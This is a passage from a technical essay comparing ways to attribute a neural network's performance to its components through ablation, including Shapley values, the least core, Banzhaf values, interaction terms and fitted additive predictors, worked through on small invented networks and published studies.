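| Banzhaf value, plus 3.75 each | 21.75 | 18.75 |
| Equal surplus | 33 | 15 |
| Mirror image of equal surplus | −12 | 30 |
| ESENSC | 10.5 | 22.5 |

W's contribution doesn't depend on any other component, so 18 seems the only reasonable credit. The Shapley value is the only rule in the table that gives it. The other rules change W's credit to offset the credits they give X, Y and Z, and the mirror image makes it negative.

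ESENSC suits house-price prediction because a single feature, such as location, changes the prediction by itself. Filters in a network like Inception-v3 usually do nothing alone, and the network usually works just as well without any one of them. ESENSC would give all such filters zero and divide the entire gap among the few that have an effect alone or when removed from the full network. In the idealised network, every filter's solo and leave-one-out effects are zero, so ESENSC is undefined. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underrepresent interactions in coalitions of intermediate size, and in a network with a dead region these interactions can account for nearly the entire gap.

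Another option is to divide the gap in proportion to the leave-one-out effects. For the classifier this gives 35.56, 26.67 and 17.78, which is close to the Shapley values. But Hiraki and colleagues found proportional rules unstable when effects have different signs. In their example, which uses solo effects instead, two players have effects of 10 and −9 and the total is 15. The effects sum to 1, so the rule multiplies each by 15 and gives the players 150 and −135.

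### The least core

The least core replaces averaging with a test of whether any group of components could object to its share. Ideally, the credits of every coalition would sum to at least what that coalition achieves by itself, measured from V(∅). This may be impossible, so the least core allows every coalition to fall short by up to ε and makes ε as small as possible. If $x(S)$ is the total credit of the components in S, the conditions are

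$$x(N)=V(N)-V(\emptyset),\qquad x(S)\ge V(S)-V(\emptyset)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S,\qquad \varepsilon\ge 0.$$

As is usual in game theory, *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) divides v(N) instead of the gap, so for a network one should subtract V(∅) first. Otherwise the classifier's empty coalition would have a value of 10 points but no members to receive them, so ε could never be less than 10.

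For the classifier, ε can be zero. A and B must together get at least 40 points, A and C must together get at least 20, and no credit can be negative. Many divisions of the 80 points meet these conditions, including the Shapley values. B can get at most 60 points and C at most 40, but A can get anything from 0 to 80.

The experimenter therefore needs a second rule to select one division. The egalitarian least core picks the division with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each component 26.67 points. The nucleolus uses each coalition's total credit minus its value. It makes the smallest of these differences as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives the components 30, 30 and 20 points. Both divisions satisfy efficiency, and neither gives A more credit than B.

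*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) shows that the rule used to divide a fixed total can change the sign of a player's credit. In the paper's six-player game, two players help most coalitions a little but destroy a large bonus when all the useful players are present. The Shapley value gives each of the two a credit of 3. Every least-core method compared in the paper gives the pair a total of −20. One method splits this into 5 and −25, while the others give each player −10.

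In the second invented classifier, the least core gives W exactly 18 points, because W alone accounts for 18 and the other three together account for 60, which add up to the whole gap. But it doesn't determine how to split the 60 points among X, Y and Z, even though they are interchangeable. The egalitarian selection gives them 20 each.

Nagarajan and colleagues recommend the least core for detecting features that help a classifier in poor conditions but hurt it in good ones. They trained an image classifier on dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog picture and on 30% of the cat pictures. In a cat picture, showing the marker raised the score for "cat" when most of the cat was hidden but lowered it when the cat was clearly visible. In most of the 100 cat pictures they tested, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than the least core did.

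Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, revealing the fire when much of the rest was already visible lowered the logit for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley credit was 3.60 and its least-core credit was 0.85. They selected regions that help in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. The two credits may also be parts of different totals, because sampled Shapley values sum to the gap, while least-core credits, as they define them, sum to v(N).

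The reason for the lower credit is simple. If D is any group of components, the rest of the network must get at least V(N∖D) − V(∅) − ε. Subtracting this from the gap leaves

$$x(D)\le V(N)-V(N\setminus D)+\varepsilon.$$

A group's credit can be at most ε more than the damage from removing the group. This limits the credit of a component that harms the intact network, but also of components that can replace each other, because removing either one alone does no damage.

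The idealised network can lose any 1,721 of its filters without a drop in score, as long as they don't include both duplicates. The total credit of each such group can be at most ε, and the smallest possible ε is about 7.4 points. Reaching it requires giving all 17,216 filters the same credit, about 0.0043 points each. The duplicates then get no more than any other filter, although removing both destroys the network. The Shapley value gives each duplicate 0.37 points, about 86 times as much. The equal surplus rule and its mirror image also divide the 74 points equally, because all the effects they start from are zero.

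The least core is also difficult to estimate for such a network. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled coalitions by keeping each image patch with probability 1/2. For Inception-v3, every network sampled this way would be dead, so the least core would not require its remaining filters to receive any credit. Almost any division of the gap without negative credits would appear acceptable with ε equal to zero. The experimenter would therefore have to search for networks that still work after losing some of their filters.

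## Whether component credits need to add up to anything

The least core, the Shapley value and the equal surplus rules differ only in how they divide the gap between the intact and fully ablated scores. None of them is a reason for credits to add up to that gap. Two invented networks, each with two components, can be used to test whether they should. Both networks score 10 when neither component is intact and 90 when both are. In the first, the chain, one component works on the other's output, so the network needs both. In the second, the backup pair, either component can do the whole job alone.

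| | Chain | Backup pair |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither intact | 10 | 10 |
| Score with one intact | 10 | 90 |
| Score with both intact | 90 | 90 |
| Shapley credits | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 80 and 80 | 0 and 0 |
| Sum of leave-one-out effects | 160 | 0 |

### The case for a total

In the chain, leave-one-out gives each component credit for all 80 points, because the network loses all 80 without it. The two credits add up to 160 points, twice the actual gain. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay about measuring people's impact, raises the same problem for counterfactual credit, another name for the leave-one-out effect, which can give each of two people credit for all the impact. Efficiency prevents this double counting. It also prevents the opposite error in the backup pair, where leave-one-out gives neither component any credit for a gain of 80 points.

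A fixed total also makes it easier to compare groups. Suppose the credits of a language model's attention heads sum to 30 points and those of its MLP blocks sum to 50. If the gap is 80, the two groups account for all of it, with nothing counted twice. Sums of leave-one-out effects don't allow this comparison, because a group full of duplicates could have a sum near zero even if the model depends heavily on it.

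Every semivalue is already in the units of the score, so when the score is accuracy, a leave-one-out effect of 80 means 80 points of accuracy. This weakens the argument, sometimes made for efficiency, that it gives attributions a unit.

The total is useful as an arithmetic check. An experimenter can measure V(N) and V(∅) directly and compare their difference with the sum of the estimated credits. A mismatch may indicate a programming error or an order that ended too early. But if the estimates come from complete random orders, the check can't show whether the experimenter sampled enough of them, because the contributions in every order telescope to the correct total. For example, a single order of the three-component classifier can give A, B and C credits of 0, 40 and 40, which sum to exactly 80 even though A should have the largest credit.

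### Payoffs and effects

In economics there is a good reason to distribute the whole total. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) traces the axiom to Pareto efficiency, the condition that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If two firms earn 80 together and pay out only 70, both could be better off by sharing the other 10. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* gives a similar example of an energy bill, where people who share an office have to pay for all the energy they used and no more.

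Credit isn't handed out to neurons, so nothing is wasted if some of the gap is left unassigned, and no one has to supply an extra 80 points when the effects in the chain sum to 160. Each effect of 80 is the correct result of a different experiment, in which one component is missing. There is no reason to expect the two results to add up to the result of a third experiment, in which both are missing.

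The researchers who brought Shapley values to lesion analysis adopted the economic framing. The title of the 2004 paper by Keinan and colleagues includes the phrase "fair attribution", and they present their method as axiomatic. They also knew of rules that don't require credits to add up to a fixed total. ModelDB, an online library of models of the nervous system, lists their references, which include Banzhaf's 1965 article on weighted voting and *Value Theory Without Efficiency* by Dubey, Neyman and Weber. Other papers on the list are about internal telephone bills and the cost of sending one transmission to many receivers, where there is an actual sum to divide.

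Their later papers defend the Shapley value by its axioms. Kaufman and colleagues call it "the definite efficient value" and use it as "the unique fair measure" of a component's contribution. Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues, in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*, describe the task as deciding "how to share the total revenue M between the players", where M is an undamaged brain's score on a test of arm movement. They choose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that is efficient, symmetric and monotone. A rule is monotone if a player's credit never falls when all of its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. They set aside the Banzhaf value because it satisfies different axioms. This justifies the choice of rule once efficiency is required, but it doesn't explain why the effects of brain damage should be shared out like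 revenue.

In Ofir-Geva and colleagues' study of 107 stroke patients, the total credit depends little on the data. They add an imaginary patient with every region destroyed and a score of 0, then calculate each region's credit as an equal share of M plus a correction, much as in Pei's formula. The corrections cancel, so the credits sum to M whatever scores the predictive model supplies. The sum is still M when they leave out the most heavily damaged brains, which they recommend because such patients may be impaired in a different way. They also compare each region's credit with the average credit instead of with zero. M cancels out of that comparison, so their conclusions about which regions matter more than average don't depend on what the credits add up to.

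Interpretability researchers have argued about the same axiom under the name of completeness. It is one of the advantages claimed for integrated gradients, a method that moves a network's activations in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and credits each activation with its part of the change in output. The credits sum to the whole change. Some researchers doubt that this property is worth having and think that no sensible rule can provide it, in Shapley's games or anywhere else. Others reply that credits with no limit on their size hardly count as attributions.

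The reply is reasonable, but a bound is a weaker requirement than a fixed sum. Dividing all credits by the sum of their absolute values would keep each one between −1 and 1 without using the gap. Completeness can also make it harder to find connections that are strong across many inputs. If a connection has a credit of +3 on one input and −3 on another, the average is 0 and the connection looks irrelevant. The root mean square is 3, which shows the connection matters, but root mean squares don't add up to any particular total.

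### Whether equal credits hide a difference

The chain and the backup pair would respond very differently to damage, yet their Shapley credits are identical. Symmetry requires two interchangeable components to have equal credits, and efficiency requires the credits to sum to 80, so each component gets 40 whatever the network scores with only one intact.

Giving each component 40 points is defensible if the question is how to divide the gap. Neither component in either network contributes more than the other, so an equal split is the only fair one. The split becomes a problem when a reader takes 40 points to mean that removing the component would lower performance by 40 points. Removing one component actually lowers performance by 80 points in the chain and not at all in the backup pair.

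Reporting an interaction alongside the credits restores the missing information. For two components i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the interaction is

$$I_{ij}(T)=V(T\cup\{i,j\})-V(T\cup\{i\})-V(T\cup\{j\})+V(T).$$

With T empty, this is 90 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 80 for the chain and 90 − 90 − 90 + 10 = −80 for the backup pair. Keinan and colleagues measure interactions as well as contributions, as do Kaufman and colleagues for their worms. For three of the four chemicals, Kaufman and colleagues find a negative interaction between the neuron pairs ASE and ASH, meaning that ASE contributes less when ASH is intact.

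The sum of the leave-one-out effects is similarly informative because it doesn't have to equal the gap. It exceeds the gap by 80 in the chain and falls short by 80 in the backup pair. A sum far above the gap suggests that components depend on each other, while a sum far below it suggests that they can replace each other.

A sum that matches the gap is harder to interpret. Suppose two components form a chain for half of the test images and a backup pair for the other half. The average scores are 10 with neither intact, 50 with only one and 90 with both. Each leave-one-out effect is 40, so the effects add up to the gap of 80. The average interaction is zero, although the components interact strongly on every image. Interactions are therefore worth calculating separately for different kinds of input.

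### Efficiency and negative interactions

Chang and colleagues argue that efficiency suits only games without negative interactions. They rewrite the Shapley value as the effect of restoring a component alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions:

$$\phi_i=V(\{i\})-V(\emptyset)+\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{t}}\sum_{j\ne i}\;\sum_{|T|=t}I_{ij}(T).$$

With two components, a component's Shapley value is its solo effect plus half of the interaction. Each component of the chain gets 0 + 40 = 40, and each component of the backup pair gets 80 − 40 = 40.

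Chang and colleagues prove that every interaction is non-negative exactly when the game is convex, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Players in a convex game have good reason to stay together, so it makes sense to divide their total earnings. The three-component classifier is convex, but neural networks usually are not, because their components can duplicate each other's work or push an output that is already near its limit. Chang and colleagues think the negative interactions in those cases make useful components look unimportant.

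Their alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), replaces every negative interaction in the formula with zero. It equals the Shapley value for convex games, so the two components in the chain still get 40 each. The two in the backup pair get 80 each. API therefore distinguishes the two networks, and its credits for the backup pair sum to twice the gap.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight players that are each present (1) or absent (0):

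$$f=\max(x_1,x_2,x_3,4x_4)+\max(6x_5,6x_6,6x_7,7x_8).$$

Player 8 can raise the output by 7 and player 4 by only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. API gives them 7 and 4, which Chang and colleagues consider more intuitive. The Shapley order can also be justified, because when everyone is present, removing player 8 lowers the output by 1, while removing player 4 lowers it by 3. Players 5 to 7 can nearly replace player 8. In this example, API measures how much a player can add but ignores how easily the others could replace it. Its eight credits sum to 32, while the full output is 11.

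Another of their examples has a non-zero empty score. It adds two S-shaped functions that each equal 5 when no features are present:

$$f=10\,\sigma(7x_1+6x_2)+10\,\sigma(2x_3+0.1x_4),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The output rises from 10 to about 18.9, so the Shapley values sum to about 8.9. Feature 1 gets 2.51 and feature 3 gets 3.73, although feature 1 has the larger effect on its own. Features 1 and 2 are effectively a backup pair, since either one brings the first function close to its limit of 10.

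API fixes the undervaluation by discarding negative interactions, not by dropping efficiency. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value also lack efficiency, but leave-one-out gives the backup pair nothing, and the Banzhaf value gives it 40 and 40, just as the Shapley value does. The drawback of discarding negative interactions is that API isn't linear. In the network that is a chain for half of its images, API gives each component 40 on the chain images and 80 on the others, an average of 60. Applied to the average scores, it gives each component 40, because the positive and negative interactions cancel in the average, leaving no negative ones to discard.

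Large networks create a worse problem. A network might score 74 when more than 90% of its 17,216 filters are intact and 0 otherwise. Its filters then have positive interactions just below the threshold, where they are needed together, and negative interactions of almost the same total size just above it, where they become superfluous. These nearly cancel in the Shapley value, which gives each filter 0.0043 points. API keeps only the positive interactions and gives each filter 7.4 points, for a total of about 127,000. If the network also scores 0 without one particular filter, both methods give that filter 7.4 points, but API gives each of the others 6.7, so it hardly distinguishes them from the indispensable one.

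Chang and colleagues recognise that removing negative interactions can mislead when a drop in the output is meaningful, as in regression. They suggest choosing how to treat these interactions for each task. For components, it seems safer to report the interactions separately than to build one treatment of them into the credits.

### A range of credits in place of one

Another option is to keep the total but give up the idea that there is one correct way to divide it. In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) studies two causes, such as two advertisements, whose combined effect is the outcome with both minus the outcome with neither. This is the same difference as the gap. Weitze argues that each cause should get its individual effect plus anywhere from none to all of what the causes produce jointly. Any split of the joint part is defensible, so Weitze recommends reporting the lowest and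 highest credit each cause could receive.

If a component's solo effect counts as its individual effect, the chain has no individual effects and a joint effect of 80, so each component's credit can be anything from 0 to 80. The backup pair has two individual effects of 80 and a joint effect of −80, which gives the same range. A credit of 40 is therefore only one possible answer in both networks. Because the ranges are identical, we can distinguish the networks only by looking at the individual and joint effects separately.

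One could extend the idea to more components by taking each component's lowest and highest marginal contribution over all orders. For the three-component classifier, the ranges are 0 to 80 for A, 0 to 60 for B and 0 to 40 for C. They are wide because no component does anything alone. In Weitze's two real examples, the ranges are wide for an experiment on message framing and narrow for a study of early-childhood programmes whose design removes most joint effects. The width comes from the choice of how to share credit and would remain even with perfect data.

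### Credits as predictions

Component credits can also serve as predictions of how a damaged network will perform. The simplest predictor starts from a base score b and adds the credits of the intact components:

$$\hat V(S)=b+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

If b is V(∅), efficiency makes this prediction exact for the fully ablated and the intact network, but doesn't constrain its accuracy for partially ablated networks. Without efficiency, an experimenter can choose b and the credits to fit all the measurements as well as possible. The table compares the two approaches for the three-component classifier.

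| Intact components | Measured (%) | Best additive fit | Shapley predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| A | 10 | 25 | 46.67 |
| B | 10 | 15 | 36.67 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 26.67 |
| B and C | 10 | 30 | 53.33 |
| A and C | 30 | 40 | 63.33 |
| A and B | 50 | 50 | 73.33 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 65 | 90 |
| Mean squared error | | 225 | 733 |

The best fit has a base of −10 and credits of 35, 25 and 15, which are the Banzhaf values. Its errors are moderate for every network. The Shapley predictor is exact for the fully ablated and intact networks but too high for all six partly ablated ones, because most of the accuracy appears only when the last component is restored.

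Exactness at the two ends causes all of the extra error here. Among additive predictors that meet this condition, the Shapley predictor has the lowest error for the classifier. For longer lists of components, it has the lowest error only if each coalition of s components counts in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

Whether this is a good trade depends on which networks matter. The intact network, which is the one people use, has an accuracy of 90%, but the best fit predicts 65%. The fit also predicts an impossible −10% for the fully ablated network, though few people will mind an error there.

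For both the chain and the backup pair, the best fit gives the same credits as the Shapley value, 40 and 40, but the base is −10 for the chain and 30 for the backup pair. Fixing both bases at 10 doubles the mean squared error from 400 to 800 and makes the two predictors identical, even though the networks differ.

Lesion researchers used prediction to define contributions before they turned to Shapley values. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, give each neuron a contribution $c_i$, add up the contributions of the intact neurons and pass the sum through a curve f that never falls:

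$$\hat P(S)=f\Big(\sum_{i\in S}c_i\Big).$$

P is the score as a fraction of the intact network's score. The algorithm adjusts the contributions and the curve in turn until the predictions stop improving. It was tested on a network of ten neurons with redundancy and feedback built in. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion combinations, the algorithm predicted scores that had a correlation of 0.9978 with the true scores on 230 test cases. It also found three redundant neurons that single lesions missed. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* develops this approach and reports significantly better predictions than single lesions allow.

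The absolute values of the contributions sum to 1 only by convention, since doubling every contribution and stretching f to match would leave all the predictions unchanged. The shape of the curve f captures the information that a fixed total leaves out. If both contributions are 0.5, the chain's curve must stay low until the sum reaches 1, while the backup pair's curve must already have risen at 0.5. Both predictors can then be exact, whereas no additive predictor can be exact for either network. However, contributions of 0.3 and 0.7 would predict the scores just as well, so prediction alone doesn't always determine the credits.

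The short formula that Kaufman and colleagues derive for yeast is a more flexible predictor because it has separate terms for groups of components. With this kind of formula, the chain scores 10 points, plus 80 if both components are intact. The backup pair scores 10 points, plus 80 for each intact component, minus 80 if both are intact. Anyone able to report these terms doesn't need to divide the joint terms among individual components.

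### Fitting effects to random ablations

Measuring every coalition is impossible for a large model, but an additive predictor needs only a sample of them. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, apply one to models that answer questions about pictures. They ask each model to name the main object in a picture, and identify the attention heads that carry the necessary information from the picture into the text. Ablating heads one at a time shows little. In 80% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of their ten models, no single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, probably because other heads compensate.

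Kim and colleagues ablate 75% of the heads at random, repeat this 10,000 times for each picture and fit a linear model to the results. They rescale the logit of the answer so that it is 0 with every head ablated and 1 with every head intact. The linear fit explains, on average, more than 77% of the variation in held-out ablations for each of the ten models.

This works partly because the ablation is mild. It replaces the signals a head would read from the image with averages from 100 other images, but the head still processes the text. The remaining heads can still affect the model's output. Inception-v3, by contrast, would no longer work with 75% of its filters missing.

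The rescaling sets the gap to 1 but doesn't make the credits sum to 1. Kim and colleagues fit the intercept freely and don't require the predictor to match either end of the gap. If every run ablates exactly 75% of the heads, the measurements can't determine the sum. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so 256 remain intact in each run. Adding 0.001 to every head's credit raises each prediction by 0.256, and lowering the intercept by 0.256 cancels this. The sum of the credits, however, has risen by 1.024, which is more than the gap itself. The measurements determine the differences between heads well, but the total depends on the penalty for large credits that Kim and colleagues include in the fit.

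If the experimenter instead keeps each component intact independently with probability p, the measurements determine the total. If the fit has no penalty, the credits approach the weighted Banzhaf values at that p as the sample grows. The table shows the result for the three-component classifier.

| p | A | B | C | Predicted empty score | Predicted intact score | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
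| 0.25 | 16.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 | 5.6 | 39.4 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 25 | 15 | −10 | 65 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 70.2 | 52.2 | 34.2 | −67.8 | 88.8 | 95 |

The fit at p = 0.9 explains the most variation, but its credits sum to 156.6 points, almost twice the gap. So a good fit at one level of damage is no evidence that the credits have the right total. Credits with the wrong total can still predict well for networks with close to the level of damage used in the fit.

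Kim and colleagues test their ranking without using a total. They count how many top-ranked heads a circuit needs for a faithfulness above 0.8, and how many it needs for a completeness below 0.2. Ranking heads by their fitted credits takes fewer heads on both counts than ranking them by single-head ablation, by attention weights or at random. Completeness requires many more heads than faithfulness, especially in larger models, which suggests that the models have spare heads. The same counts distinguish the two small networks. The chain works only with both components and fails after losing one, while the backup pair works with either one and fails only after losing both.

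### Which uses need a total

A total is essential for saying how much of a network's performance belongs to each group of components, and it also helps explain changes in performance. Suppose further training raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 94% while its fully ablated score stays at 10%. The changes in the components' Shapley credits sum to four points, so a researcher can trace the whole improvement to the components. The changes in their leave-one-out effects need not sum to four points, and the sum could be negative if training makes the components better at replacing each other.

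Some uses need the contributions to have a fixed sum, but that sum doesn't have to equal the gap. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues measure how localised a task is by the spread of the neurons' contributions, from 0 when all are equal to 1 when one neuron contributes everything. Without a fixed sum, multiplying every contribution by ten would make the task appear more localised. Any fixed sum would do, and they use 1. The measure is 0 for both the chain and the backup pair, so it can't distinguish a task whose parts are all necessary from one whose parts are all replaceable.

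Deciding which components to remove doesn't require credits that add up to a total. Weitze argues that attribution is often a poor guide to decisions, and that it is better to solve the decision problem directly when possible. For pruning, that means testing the network with the chosen filters removed. Credits can suggest candidates for removal, as when Aharonov-Barki and colleagues propose removing elements in order of contribution, but this uses only the order of the credits.
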